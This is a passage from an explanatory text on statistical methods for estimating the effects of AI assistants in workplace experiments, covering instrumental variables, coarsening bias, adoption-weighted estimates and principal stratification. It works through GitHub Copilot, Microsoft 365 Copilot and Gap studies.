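At Alibaba the assistant made a suggestion at the start of a chat, so agents had to decide many times a day whether to use it. Most office software is easier to forget, and an employee may first open an assistant four months after receiving a licence, or try it for a week and then return only before deadlines. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes current adoption as "widespread but shallow". People use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers have adopted it.

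Researchers who follow workers for months usually define use in one of three ways. They count a worker as a user from her first recorded use onwards, count her only if she used the tool in more than a set share of weeks, or measure the share of her weeks, hours or tasks in which she used it. The table applies these definitions to three invented developers in a 26-week trial, each working 40 hours a week.

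| Developer | Ever used | Used in at least half of weeks | Share of weeks | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: one afternoon in week 2 | Yes | No | 4% | 0.4% |
| Ben: one full day in each of 12 weeks | Yes | No | 46% | 9% |
| Carla: five minutes in each of 13 weeks | Yes | Yes | 50% | 0.1% |

Only Carla passes the weekly threshold, although Ben used the assistant for almost 90 times as long.

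Comparing heavy use with light use directly would not isolate the tool's effect, because heavy use could go with high output even if the tool did nothing. In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, an observational study, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) ask whether engineers who use this coding assistant more differ from those who use it less, and whether an engineer's Copilot-heavy weeks are just busy weeks.

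### The average causal response

When use comes in degrees, as at Alibaba, the ITT effect divided by the first stage is a weighted average of the effects of each step up in use. Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens proved this in 1995 and called this weighted average the *average causal response*.

Suppose a firm gives an assistant to a random half of its staff, and the other half cannot get it. In the treatment group, 30% never use it, 40% use it occasionally and 30% use it regularly. Occasional use raises a worker's weekly output by 4 units and regular use by 10, so moving from occasional to regular use adds another 6.

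Assignment moves 70% of the treatment group from no use to at least occasional use, including 30% of the group who move up a second level. The first step adds 4 units to the outcome and the second adds another 6, so the ITT effect is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6 units. If the researchers score the levels 0, 1 and 2, the first stage is the average number of levels gained, 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. Dividing the ITT effect by the first stage gives 4.6 units per level, an average of the two steps' effects with weights of 70% and 30%.

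With any number of levels, the result is

ITT effect / first stage = Σ w_j × E[Y_j − Y_(j−1) | D(1) ≥ j > D(0)],

where Y_j is a worker's output at level j of use, and D(1) and D(0) are now the levels she would choose in the treatment and control groups. The expectation, written E[ ], is the average gain from step j among the workers whom assignment carries past it. The weight w_j is the share of such workers, divided by the sum of these shares over all steps. The formula requires the exclusion restriction and a version of monotonicity, that nobody uses the tool less because the firm offered it.

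Researchers can calculate the weights from the usage log. The share of workers whom assignment moves from below level j to level j or above is the share of the treatment group at level j or above, minus the same share in the control group. Researchers can't estimate the gain at each step separately, because the experiment provides only one ITT effect for all steps together.

The result is an average over steps between levels of use, and different people take different steps. In the example, regular users count twice, once for each step, and occasional users count once. The result also depends on how use is scaled. If occasional use means one day a week and regular use means four, the first stage is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.6 days, and the same data give 2.9 units per day of use.

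### When a threshold inflates the effect

Many researchers prefer a yes-or-no measure because "the effect of regular use" is easier to explain than an average over steps. If the researchers in the example count only regular users, the first stage falls to 30% and the estimated effect becomes 4.6 / 0.3 = 15.3 units, although regular use adds only 10.

The extra 5.3 units come from the occasional users. Their gains add 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 units to the ITT effect, but the calculation counts them as unaffected and assigns those units to the regular users, which adds 1.6 / 0.3 = 5.3 units to the estimated effect per regular user. The political scientist John Marshall (2016) named this error *coarsening bias* because it arises when researchers reduce a graded treatment to fewer levels.

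Counting everyone who ever used the assistant avoids the bias. The estimate is then 4.6 / 0.7 = 6.6 units, the true average gain among users, some of whom gained 4 units and others 10. But a manager cannot use that figure to find the gain from regular use.

Coarsening makes an effect look too large only if the people below the threshold are affected in the same direction as those above it. Occasional users might instead lose output because they spend time learning a tool they seldom use. If each of them lost 2 units, the ITT effect would be 0.3 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2, and the estimated effect of regular use would be 7.3, below the true effect of 10.

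The bias grows as the threshold rises, because the gains of people below it are attributed to fewer people above it. It disappears if use below the threshold has no effect, or if assignment does not change how many people use the tool but stay below the threshold. The second condition rarely holds when the control group has no access, because assignment then changed the use of every occasional user in the treatment group.

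### Three experiments with GitHub Copilot

Cui and colleagues study slow adoption of GitHub Copilot, which in 2022 and 2023 suggested the next lines of code as a developer typed. Microsoft began its experiment in September 2022 with 1,746 developers and randomised almost two-thirds of them by team. Accenture, a consulting company, began in July 2023 with 320 developers in Southeast Asia. An unnamed electronics manufacturer invited 3,054 developers in random order in September and October 2023.

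The main outcome is the number of completed *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues review before accepting. This is a sensible but noisy measure of work. Microsoft developers averaged 0.86 a week before the experiment. In most weeks a developer completed none, and the highest weekly count for a developer was 892.

Cui and colleagues use an "ever used" rule: a developer counts as a user from the week she first uses Copilot, even if she never opens it again. They chose this rule to capture willingness to try the tool, although they also have data on how many suggestions each user received and accepted. They lack detailed usage data for the early months at Microsoft, so there they count anyone who registered. Counting people who signed up but never tried Copilot inflates the first stage, which makes the estimated effect of use somewhat too small.

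This rule avoids coarsening bias, and the estimate is the effect of having adopted Copilot, at whatever intensity people used it afterwards.

#### A large experiment with few users

Microsoft invited the treatment group by email, and only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. ChatGPT had not yet been released, and few developers knew what a coding assistant could do. Microsoft sent reminders on 15 and 28 February 2023, which raised take-up to 42.5% within two weeks. By then developers in the control group had heard about such tools and were asking for access. Microsoft gave them access in April and ended the experiment earlier than planned, so the groups differed substantially in use for only a short part of the trial's seven or eight months.

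The control group then adopted quickly. By January 2024, 64.0% of the control group had used Copilot, compared with 75.6% of the treatment group. Accenture had offered training and asked managers to encourage use from the start, and take-up there levelled off at just over 60% within two months. The electronics manufacturer invited everybody within six weeks, so its early and late groups differed in access for at most six weeks.

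The next table shows the effect of adopting Copilot on weekly pull requests, as a percentage of their average before the experiment. The experimental estimates use assignment as an instrument for adoption. The non-experimental estimates compare the change in each developer's output after adopting Copilot with the change over the same weeks among developers who had not recently adopted it. Standard errors are in brackets.

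| Company | Experimental estimate | Non-experimental estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27.38% (12.88) | +7.63% (2.49) |
| Accenture | +17.94% (18.72) | +52.65% (9.46) |
| Electronics manufacturer | +54.03% (42.63) | +1.70% (2.47) |
| Pooled | +26.08% (10.3) | +6.24% (1.72) |

The estimated 27% increase at Microsoft amounts to about one additional pull request every four weeks. Microsoft is the only company whose experimental estimate is statistically significant on its own, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 53%.

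The pooled estimate of 26.08% weights each company by one over its squared standard error, so Microsoft contributes 64%, Accenture 30% and the electronics manufacturer 6%. Accenture's 320 developers count five times as much as the manufacturer's 3,054 because the manufacturer's treatment and control groups differed in access only briefly. Their adoption therefore differed little, which made the estimate less precise. In the abstract of the version published in *Management Science*, Cui and colleagues warn that each experiment is noisy and that results vary across them. The pooled estimate is best read as evidence that Copilot raised this measure of output, by an amount that could be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

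Accenture abandoned another experiment after a layoff affected 42% of the participants. No data on Copilot use survived, so Cui and colleagues had to make assumptions about adoption to estimate the effect of use. The estimate was −39% with a standard error of 37, and including it lowers the pooled estimate to 21.34%. An ITT estimate would not have needed the missing usage data, though a layoff on that scale could have distorted it too.

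#### Why the non-experimental estimates disagree

The non-experimental estimates look far more precise, but they are not consistently higher or lower than the experimental ones. The experimental effect is more than three times the non-experimental one at Microsoft and a third of it at Accenture.

Cui and colleagues suggest that the two estimates may describe different groups of people. The non-experimental estimate is the average effect among everyone who adopted Copilot, provided that output would otherwise have followed the same trend for adopters and non-adopters. The experimental estimate covers those who adopted because of the invitation. Junior developers who read every company email might respond most to an invitation and also gain most from Copilot, which would raise the experimental estimate. That estimate would be lower if invitations mainly reached people who write little code.

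A simpler explanation is that the trends differed. Accenture's developers had a pull request in only 13% of weeks. Someone who moved from planning to a coding project might have installed Copilot and started submitting pull requests in the same week, and the non-experimental method would attribute the whole increase to Copilot. Chance may explain much of the remaining difference, since the experimental estimates are so imprecise that even the pooled non-experimental figure of 6.24% lies just inside the experimental confidence interval.

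### Giving more weight to weeks with a larger adoption gap

Once the control group has access, the difference in use between the groups shrinks, while each further week still adds noise from weekly output. Cui and colleagues keep the weeks after April 2023, because the treatment group stayed ahead in adoption for months, and weight each week by the gap in adoption between the groups. They credit the idea to Coussens and Spiess (2021) and Huntington-Klein (2020), who analysed it for differences in take-up between people. Cui and colleagues apply it to differences over time.

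A simplified version shows how it works. Let g be the adoption gap in a given week and ITT that week's difference in output. Then

unweighted estimate = Σ ITT / Σ g, and weighted estimate = Σ (g × ITT) / Σ g².

Suppose the gap in use between the groups is 10 percentage points for 20 weeks and 40 points for the next five, and each week's difference in output has a standard error of 4%. The standard error is then 5% for the unweighted estimate and 4% for the weighted one. Adding 25 weeks in which both groups use the tool equally raises the unweighted standard error to 7%, although those weeks contain no information about the tool's effect. The weighted standard error stays at 4% because those weeks have no weight.

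Weighting also changes how much each week counts towards the estimate. In this example, the first 20 weeks and the last five count equally in the unweighted estimate, but the last five carry 80% of the weight in the weighted one. If the tool raised output by 5% in the early weeks and 15% in the later ones, perhaps because the vendor improved it, the unweighted estimate would be 10% and the weighted one 13%. Both would be correct averages for their respective weights.

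The Microsoft estimate gives more weight to March 2023, when many users had only just started using Copilot after a reminder, so it disproportionately reflects the tool's early effect on people who had ignored the first email. It may understate the long-run effect if developers take months to learn the tool. Cui and colleagues find signs in their non-experimental estimates that the effect grows over time, but their experimental estimates are too imprecise to confirm this.

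#### How much weighting changed one result

Weighting made a large difference to Microsoft's results on code quality. Cui and colleagues report three estimates of Copilot's effect on the approval rate, which is the share of a pull request's reviewers who approved it. They express each estimate as a percentage of the average approval rate, 60%.

| Estimate | Change in approval rate | Standard error | In percentage points |
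|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of access (ITT) | +3.78% | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| Effect of adoption, unweighted | +24.02% | 11.54 | 14.4 |
| Effect of adoption, weighted | +9.88% | 3.28 | 5.9 |

The weighted estimate of the effect of adoption is less than half the unweighted one, even though both come from the same experiment and use the same "ever used" rule. If the true effect was constant over time, both estimate the same quantity and differ only by chance. Chance could quite possibly explain the difference of 14 percentage points, which has a standard error of about 11 if weighting is the most precise method available. If the effect changed over time, the estimates also differ because they weight the weeks differently.

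The smaller figure is more believable because the unweighted method performs badly on the other quality measures. It estimates a −127% change in merge conflicts, where two people's edits to the code clash, which is impossible because the number of conflicts cannot fall below zero. It also estimates that pull requests took 59% longer to complete, compared with 7% less time under the weighted method. None of these estimates is statistically significant, so they provide little evidence about Copilot, but they show how dividing a noisy effect by a small first stage can produce implausible results.

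The ITT and unweighted estimates evidently differ in more than division by the first stage, perhaps in the weeks or controls they include. For conflicts per file, the ITT estimate is positive and the unweighted estimate is negative, but dividing by a positive first stage cannot change an estimate's sign.

Approval rates can also be calculated only for weeks in which a developer submitted a pull request. If Copilot led developers to submit additional small, uncontroversial changes, the approval rate could rise without any improvement in the code they would have submitted anyway. This could affect even the ITT estimate, despite random assignment.

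Weights based on adoption are less open to abuse than weights based on output, because they cannot directly favour weeks with good results. But Cui and colleagues registered the experiment only after it had taken place, so no earlier plan committed them to this method. They report the less precise unweighted productivity results in an appendix, which is the right precaution.

#### When "ever used" hides unequal experience

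The "ever used" rule becomes harder to defend once the control group starts using the tool. In January 2024, a treated developer who had adopted Copilot in March 2023 and a control developer who had adopted it the previous week both counted as users. If practice makes Copilot more useful, assignment still raised the treated developer's output, but the yes-or-no measure shows no difference in use.

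The resulting bias can be large because the adoption gap was by then only 75.6 − 64.0 = 11.6 points. Suppose the 64% who would have adopted under either assignment were 2% more productive in the treatment group because of their longer experience. This would add 0.64 × 2 = 1.3 percentage points to the ITT effect, which become 11 points in the estimated effect of adoption after dividing by 0.116. Weeks with such a small gap have little weight in the preferred analysis, which is another argument for the weighting. Measuring months of experience instead of adoption would deal with the problem more directly, but the estimate would then average over months that may have very different effects.

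### Regular use of Microsoft 365 Copilot

In the trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for email, meetings and documents, more than 90% of treated workers tried the tool within six months. But in the latest version of the study, from May 2025, Dillon and colleagues report that the average treated worker used it in 41% of weeks and only 1.6% used it every week. An "ever used" rule would put nearly all of these workers in one category, which makes a threshold based on frequency of use appealing.

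Dillon and colleagues changed their threshold for regular use between two versions of the study. In the April version, they called a worker a regular user if she used Copilot in at least 42% of weeks, the median among treated workers. In the May version, they required at least half of the weeks and also added ten firms.

| | April 2025 version | May 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 56 | 66 |
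| Average share of weeks with use | 45% | 41% |
| Lowest and highest firm average | 21% and 75% | 6.3% and 75% |
| Threshold for regular use | 42% of weeks | 50% of weeks |
| Weekly email time saved by access (ITT) | 1.35 hours | 1.3 hours |
| First stage implied by the two effects | 46% | 36% |
| Weekly email time saved by regular use (LATE) | 2.95 hours | 3.6 hours |

The saving from regular use grew by a fifth, although the saving from access barely changed. All of that growth comes from the first stage, which shrank because the threshold was stricter and firms with little use joined the sample. A reader who saw only the headline effects, a 25% cut in email time in April and a 31% cut in May, might think that Copilot was more useful than first reported.

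The new threshold, half of the weeks, still has the advantage of meaning the same in any sample. A median depends on who is in the sample, and adding the ten firms lowered it to 39% of weeks. If the definition had followed the median, "regular use" would have required fewer weeks of use just because other people used Copilot less.

#### What the threshold assumes

The 3.6-hour estimate is correct only if access did not change how much time treated workers spent on email when they used Copilot in fewer than half of the weeks. Under this assumption, someone who used it in 12 of the 26 weeks saved no time on average over the whole period, while someone who used it in 13 may have saved several hours a week.

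Other definitions of a user give different answers from the same 1.3 hours. The figures in the first and last rows below are rough because they ignore the few control workers who obtained licences.

| Definition of use | First stage | Weekly email time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Used Copilot at least once | about 90% | 1.4 hours |
| Used it in at least half of weeks | about 36% | 3.6 hours |
| Share of weeks with use, scaled up to every week | about 41% | 3.2 hours |

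The estimated time saving for people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks is higher than the estimate for using it every week. If the saving were proportional to the weeks of use, a worker who used Copilot in 70% of weeks would save 2.2 hours. The threshold estimate is higher because it attributes lighter users' savings to regular users.

About 54% of treated workers used Copilot without becoming regular users by the May definition. If each of them saved half an hour of email time a week, they would account for 0.27 of the 1.3 hours, and the effect of regular use would be (1.3 − 0.27) / 0.36 = 2.9 hours. If they each saved a full hour, the effect would be 2.1 hours.

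Some evidence suggests that the threshold may do little harm. In the April version, the share of treated workers using Copilot in a given week fell from a peak of 60% at the start to about 40% in the final two months. Dillon and colleagues report that the saving in email time appeared in the first month and persisted throughout the study. If every week of use saved the same amount of time, the saving should have shrunk by about a third. Perhaps the people who stopped after a few weeks had never saved much. But those who continued may also have become better at using Copilot, so we can't tell from this pattern how much time light users saved.

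The change in threshold cannot explain every difference between the versions. Changing the definition of use multiplies all the estimated effects by roughly the same factor, here about 0.46 / 0.36 = 1.3, but the estimated gain in uninterrupted working time for regular users doubled, from about two hours a week to about four. The additional firms or other revisions must have contributed to that increase.

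#### A week of use in which program?

Dillon and colleagues count a worker as using Copilot in a given week if she used it in any application. Workers were most likely to use it in Teams, for example to summarise a video meeting, and next most likely to use it in Outlook, for email. Someone who asked for a meeting summary every week but never used Copilot in Outlook therefore counts as a regular user in the estimate for email.

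Counting only use in Outlook would bring the definition closer to the outcome, but it could misattribute time saved through Teams. A good meeting summary in Teams might make a follow-up email unnecessary, and the calculation would then attribute that saving to the people who used Copilot in Outlook. The broader definition at least includes every way Copilot itself could have saved time.

A week of use also involves more activity at some firms than at others. In an analysis in the April version, users at firms where many people used Copilot took more actions with it in Teams than users at other firms, but about the same number in Outlook. Counting actions would capture this difference, but it would also give ten requests for small changes to one email more weight than a single request that produced a usable draft.

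The April version classifies each worker once, from her use over the whole period after licences arrived. A worker who ignored Copilot for three months and used it every week for the other three counts as a regular user in all six, whichever came first. This does not affect the ITT estimate, but it means that a month-by-month chart of the effect of regular use doesn't show what happened after people began to use Copilot. The "ever used" rule handles late starters better, since a developer counts as a user only once she adopts, but it still counts her after she stops.

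#### Comparing groups that use the tool at different rates

ITT effects may differ between two groups of workers because one group gained more from using the tool or because more of its members used it. In the April version, access saved 1.50 hours of email time among workers with an above-median share of close colleagues who had Copilot, and 1.27 hours among the rest. The effects of regular use were almost equal, at 3.04 and 2.97 hours. The implied first stages are about 49% and 43%, so the first group saved more time mainly because more of its members became regular users.

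At Microsoft, developers with shorter tenure were also more likely to adopt GitHub Copilot. By the end of the period Cui and colleagues study, 81.6% of them had adopted it, compared with 72.1% of longer-tenured developers. Access would therefore raise output more among newer developers even if adopting Copilot had the same effect on both groups.

Cui and colleagues argue that managers should be wary of ITT estimates from the early months of their experiments, because adoption has risen so much since, and that the effect of adoption may be a better guide. This is reasonable if later adopters gain as much as those who responded to the first invitations, but we can't tell from the 2022 and 2023 invitations whether they do. Today's tools also do much more than complete a line of code, so the effect of adopting them may differ.

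### AI scribes and the share of visits

Use of an AI scribe can be counted in visits, because each note belongs to one visit. In the UCLA trial, access to Nabla cut the time physicians spent on notes by 9.5%, and about 85% of physicians with access to a scribe used it at least once.

If every physician who tried the scribe counts as a user, the estimated saving is 9.5 / 0.85, or about 11%, averaged over all their visits, including those in which they left it off. If use is measured as the share of visits, which was about a third, the estimate is the saving of almost 30% calculated earlier. A threshold such as "used in at least half of visits" would give a third estimate, and would require assuming that a physician who used the scribe in four visits out of ten saved no time in any of them.

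The share of visits is therefore the best of the three definitions here, but a hospital still can't tell from it what would happen if physicians used the scribe every time. Physicians may turn it on for long conversations that are slow to write up and leave it off for a repeat prescription that needs only a two-line note. If so, the scribe would save much less time per visit in the two-thirds of visits where they don't currently use it.

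## Can treated workers be regrouped by how well they complied?

Sorting treated workers by how fully they complied, and comparing each group with the whole control group, can make a useless method look effective, because compliance may depend on how productive workers already were. Suppose a firm teaches a random half of its staff a new way of working with an AI assistant, and the method has no effect on anyone. Conscientious workers, who produce 110 units a week anyway, follow it fully. Average workers, who produce 100, follow parts of it, and overloaded workers, who produce 90, ignore it. If the three types are equally common, the control group averages 100. Full compliance then appears to add 10 units, partial compliance to add nothing, and ignoring the method to reduce output by 10.

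The full compliers should be compared with the conscientious third of the control group, who also produce 110. But nobody taught the control group the method, so the firm can't tell who would have followed it. The same missing information undermined the comparison of customer-support agents by initial adherence and weakened the placebo test on Alibaba's never-takers.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that adjusting for, or selecting on, something the treatment could have changed can bias results by any amount in either direction, and that a larger sample does not remove the bias. Of the 75 experimental studies they reviewed from three leading political science journals, 35 had done this, and about a quarter had dropped participants or analysed only some of them on such grounds.

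In the student study described earlier, about 70% of those allowed to use AI did so. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* uses chat logs to classify 61% of these users as working with the AI, mainly by asking for explanations, 9% as having it do the work, and 27% as doing both. It compares each type with the whole control group and reports that gains lasted for students who worked with the AI and faded for those who had it do the work. The way they used the AI may explain this difference, but students who ask a chatbot to explain things might also have learned more than the others from Wikipedia. And with 211 students in the experiment, 9% of the users is about seven people. Random assignment supports the overall gain of 7.2 percentage points on the immediate test, but not the comparison by type.

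### A protocol that most pairs did not follow

Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), who are Microsoft employees, faced this problem in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, an experiment at the clothing retailer Gap. All 388 participants had Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The experiment randomly assigned half of the 194 pairs to each group and varied only how people used the tool.

In the first task, each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in its part of the business. Control pairs worked however they liked. Treated pairs had to discuss the plan on Microsoft Teams, which transcribed the conversation, and then ask Copilot to write a first draft from the transcript. In the second task, participants worked alone on a response to concerns about AI. Beforehand, control participants learned Copilot's features, while treated participants attended a session that presented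 AI as a "thought partner" to brief and question.

Many treated pairs could not carry out the protocol. Technical or logistical problems kept some from connecting, and others met but used Copilot separately. Of the 97 treated pairs, 26 produced no document, compared with 4 of the 97 control pairs. A language model graded the remaining documents on a scale from 2 to 22. Treated pairs averaged 10.7 and control pairs 15.6, a difference of 5.0 points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 6.7).

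Farach and colleagues then used survey answers to divide the treated participants into three groups. They classed 77 as "stranded", meaning they could not meet their partner, 51 as having met but used Copilot separately, and 37 as having used it together as intended. The other 29 of the 194 treated participants did not answer the questions. The next table gives the estimated average scores for pairs that submitted a document and had survey data.

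| Group | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 84 | 17.2 |
| Treated, used Copilot together | 22 | 12.5 |
| Treated, could not meet | 23 | 12.3 |
| Treated, met but used Copilot separately | 17 | 9.8 |

Even the pairs that followed the protocol scored 4.7 points below the control average, but this gap can't be taken as the protocol's effect on them. They may have had better connections, emptier calendars or more patience than the rest, and nobody knows how similar control pairs scored. The table also omits the 26 treated pairs without a document, where the protocol may have gone worst. The control average is 1.6 points higher in this table than among all 93 control pairs with documents, which suggests that pairs without survey answers wrote weaker plans, although statistical adjustment may explain part of the difference.

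The classification is also uncertain. The 22 pairs that used Copilot together contain 44 people, but only 37 people in the whole treatment group were classified as having done so. In at least seven of these pairs, therefore, one partner either gave no usable answer or described the same half-hour differently.

Dividing the ITT effect by the share of compliers does not give a plausible estimate of the effect on compliers. Only 22% of the classified participants used Copilot as intended, and dividing the 5.0-point fall by 0.22 gives a fall of more than 22 points on a scale with a range of 20. Even the 35% share among pairs in the table implies a fall of 14 points. These estimates are probably too large because the protocol also harmed pairs that failed to follow it, for instance by using up their time while they tried to connect. *Sensitivity analysis for principal ignorability violation* (2023)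 states that, in general, the exclusion restriction is unsuitable when non-compliers receive part of the treatment.

#### Morning and afternoon

All control pairs worked in the morning and all treated pairs in the afternoon, so even the ITT effect combines the effect of the instructions with that of the time of day. Farach and colleagues point out that the difference in scores, 0.81 standard deviations, is about three times the largest time-of-day effects in the psychology literature. Tiredness alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but they concede that they can't rule out other afternoon problems, such as a busier network. A slow network would be a particular problem here because it would have stranded treated pairs that needed a video call.

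They also argue that the protocol itself mattered, because the three treated groups differed by up to 2.7 points even though all of them worked in the afternoon. This is weak evidence. With 22 and 17 pairs and a standard deviation of about 6, the difference between the highest and lowest groups has a standard error of about 2 points. The difference could be due to chance or to the kinds of pairs in each group.

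#### What the researchers treat as causal

The main analyses compare participants as assigned. Because of the two sessions, Farach and colleagues mostly write that the protocol "was associated with" worse documents, a weaker claim than a randomised experiment would normally support. They call the compliance groups descriptive, state that they defined them after seeing what happened, and report no p-values for them. This is sensible, but readers can still compare 12.5 with 17.2, and the argument about the afternoon relies on differences between the groups.

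The results for the training session are less clear. Treated participants averaged 18.1 out of 20 and control participants 17.3, a difference that could be due to chance. More treated participants got full marks (77% against 62%), but the researchers chose that measure after finding that 68% of all documents had a perfect score. Only 87 of 194 treated participants submitted a document, compared with 123 of 194 in the control group.

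They also checked whether the language model had simply given longer work higher scores, since control pairs wrote 740 words on average and treated pairs 454. Adjusting for word count reduces the effect of the protocol from 5.0 points to 3.3. But the protocol may have changed how much pairs wrote, so this adjustment has the same problem as sorting by compliance. If pairs wrote less because the protocol wasted their time, the adjustment removes part of the real effect.

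### Grouping by traits measured beforehand

If a firm records workers' experience or past performance before random assignment, it can divide the treated and control groups in the same way, and the comparison within each subgroup remains randomised. Farach and colleagues did this with earlier experience of AI and found no evidence that the effect differed between subgroups (p = 0.86).

This remedy requires few assumptions, but collecting the information can change behaviour. Blackwell and colleagues warn that questions asked before an experiment can prime participants, in some cases for weeks. Employees who have just answered a survey about whether they trust AI might use a new assistant more warily. Using records the firm already holds, such as earlier customer ratings, avoids this problem.

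The method estimates the effect of assignment on a group such as experienced workers, not on those who comply. The two effects would be the same only if experience predicted compliance perfectly. At Alibaba, Ni and colleagues found that agents with shorter tenure, longer chats and fewer simultaneous chats before the trial tended to use the assistant more, but these characteristics did not predict use perfectly.

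### Predicting who would have complied

In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed *principal stratification*, which groups people by what they would do under each assignment instead of by what they did. These groups, called *principal strata*, include compliers, never-takers and always-takers. Assignment cannot change a person's stratum, so *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (Ding and Lu, 2016) treats membership like a trait that existed before the experiment. Comparing treated and control workers within a stratum would be as fair as comparing them in the whole experiment.

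It is hard to identify who belongs to a stratum. Feller, Mealli and Miratrix (2016), in *Principal Score Methods*, imagine a tutoring programme in which pupils must attend one session a week and may attend a second. Control pupils get no tutoring, so we can't observe which of them would have chosen the second session. Assuming that one session has no effect would avoid this problem, but it risks the coarsening bias described earlier. A stratum can also be hard to define. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* gives the example of people who would complete an internet-based programme if assigned to it, and notes that it is often unclear what counts as completing one.

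A *principal score* is the probability that someone belongs to a stratum, given traits recorded beforehand. Suppose half of a firm's workers are experienced and half are new. In the treatment group, 80% of the experienced workers and 20% of the new ones follow a protocol fully, and these compliers average 101 units. In the control group, experienced workers average 100 units and new ones 80, so the overall average is 90. Comparing the compliers with the whole control group gives an effect of 11 units.

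But four-fifths of the compliers are experienced. A better benchmark gives experienced control workers the same weight, 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 80 = 96, and the estimated effect falls to 5. With many traits, researchers fit a model of compliance in the treatment group, use it to calculate a score p_i for each control worker, and estimate

effect on full compliers = mean output of treated full compliers − Σ(p_i × Y_i) / Σp_i,

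where Y_i is output and the sums run over the control group.

The calculation assumes *principal ignorability*, which means that among workers with the same recorded traits, those who would comply and those who wouldn't would produce the same on average without the protocol. If the compliers in the example are also more conscientious, and would have produced 5 units more than the average for their experience group even without the protocol, the correct benchmark is 101 and the protocol had no effect.

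Researchers cannot use the experiment's data to test this assumption about the control group. Feller and colleagues applied the method to Head Start, an American preschool programme, using 20 recorded characteristics, including an earlier test score, and still called the assumption "quite heroic". In their simulations, when the strata had an unrecorded difference of half a standard deviation, the estimates averaged 0.75 although the true effect was 0.5. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 1% of the time.

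Principal scores would probably have worked poorly at Gap. The baseline survey covered job level, AI experience and remote participation, but whether a pair could connect that afternoon may have depended mostly on things no survey could record in advance.

Ding and Lu recommend constructing the weights before looking at any outcomes, so that researchers can't choose the model that produces the effect they want. They also argue that researchers should always report a sensitivity analysis with the estimates, because the data cannot validate the assumptions.

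A simpler variant splits both groups into likely and unlikely compliers and compares treated with control workers among the likely ones. Feller and colleagues show that this doesn't estimate the effect on compliers, because the likely group includes people who ignore the protocol. But it does correctly estimate the effect of assignment on workers whom the firm would predict to comply. A manager may find that more useful, because a manager deciding whom to train can observe a prediction but not whether someone is a complier. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* cites an objection by Stensrud and Dukes that principal strata, such as compliers, "are not observable when the [treatment] decision is made".

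### Calculating the best and worst case

Bounds replace the prediction with a range. Farach and colleagues used a method published by the economist David Lee in 2009 to deal with the missing documents. If the protocol never helped a pair finish when it would otherwise have failed, the 71 treated pairs with documents correspond to 71 of the 93 control pairs. The other 22 control pairs would not have finished under the protocol, but they can't be identified from the data. Removing the 22 best control documents gives an effect of −3.3 points, and removing the 22 worst gives −7.0. Both estimates apply to pairs that would finish under either assignment, which is itself a principal stratum. Missing documents alone therefore can't explain the lower scores, though the afternoon session still might. For the training session, the bounds run from −1.6 to +1.9 points, so the direction of its effect is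 uncertain.

By the same reasoning, the compliance table provides little information about the pairs that followed the protocol. They make up about a third of the treated pairs in the table, so their counterparts are about a third of the control pairs, but we don't know which third. If control scores roughly follow a bell curve, the lowest third averages about 11, while no group can average more than 22. The effect on pairs that used Copilot together could then be anywhere from −9.5 to about +2, even before allowing for missing documents and the time of day.

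Bounds are often too wide to be useful, as Feller and colleagues and Ding and Lu acknowledge. Park, Lu and Yang (2026), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability*, narrow them by using the whole distribution of outcomes and limiting how large hidden differences can be. Suppose half of a group are compliers and outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a person's outcome can change the odds that she is a complier by a factor of up to five, the compliers' average must lie between 0.33 and 0.67. With the same limit but only the group's average and range, the interval would be 0.17 to 0.83. Park and colleagues applied the method to an Oregon lottery that let people apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Allowing for even modest hidden differences, they could not rule out that there was no effect on the compliers'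 mental health.

Chen, Harhay and Li (2026), in *Beyond principal ignorability*, calculate how strong a hidden trait would have to be to cancel an effect, without ruling out defiers or direct effects of assignment. If the trait is up to a times as common in one stratum as in the other, and changes the expected outcome by a factor of up to b, the averages of the two strata can differ by a factor of at most

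a × b / (a + b − 1).

A trait that is twice as common among compliers and doubles output could create a gap in output of up to a factor of 4/3. In the example with experienced and new workers, a gap that large would more than cancel the estimated effect of 5 units. Researchers can then ask people who know the workplace whether such a trait is plausible.

### Diagnosing a failed rollout

The shares of treated workers in each compliance group are useful even without a comparison with the control group. At Gap, 77 of the 194 treated participants said they could not meet their partner. Another 29 did not answer, so the true share is between 40% and 55%. Between 19% and 34% used Copilot with their partner as intended, so the protocol failed in most cases even if all 29 complied.

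This helps to interpret the ITT effect, which alone can't show whether the protocol was bad or was good but people were unable to carry it out. The company would need to get pairs connected reliably before testing the protocol again. If most pairs had instead met but used Copilot separately, better connections would not have helped, and the more likely problem would have been that people saw no advantage in drafting together.

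Survey answers are unreliable evidence for this diagnosis, because someone who missed the deadline has a reason to blame the connection. Meeting logs would show whether the partners joined the same call. Breaking the groups down by job level, department and remote working could show where the rollout failed. Feller and colleagues note that principal scores can describe who responds to an offer even when principal ignorability does not hold. A table of this breakdown does not need the control group's outcome, and omitting it would keep readers from subtracting it from each treated group's outcome.

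## What happens when the control group also uses AI or learns from those who do?

A control group shows how people work without a new AI tool only if its members don't use it. Control group members may obtain the tested tool or use a substitute such as a public chatbot, and either is called *contamination*. They may also gain or lose from the work of treated colleagues, which is called a *spillover*.

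In the earlier example, 40% of the firm's treatment group use the tool, and each user gains 10 units of weekly output. The table shows how the estimates depend on what happens in the control group.

| In the control group | ITT effect | First stage | ITT effect / first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
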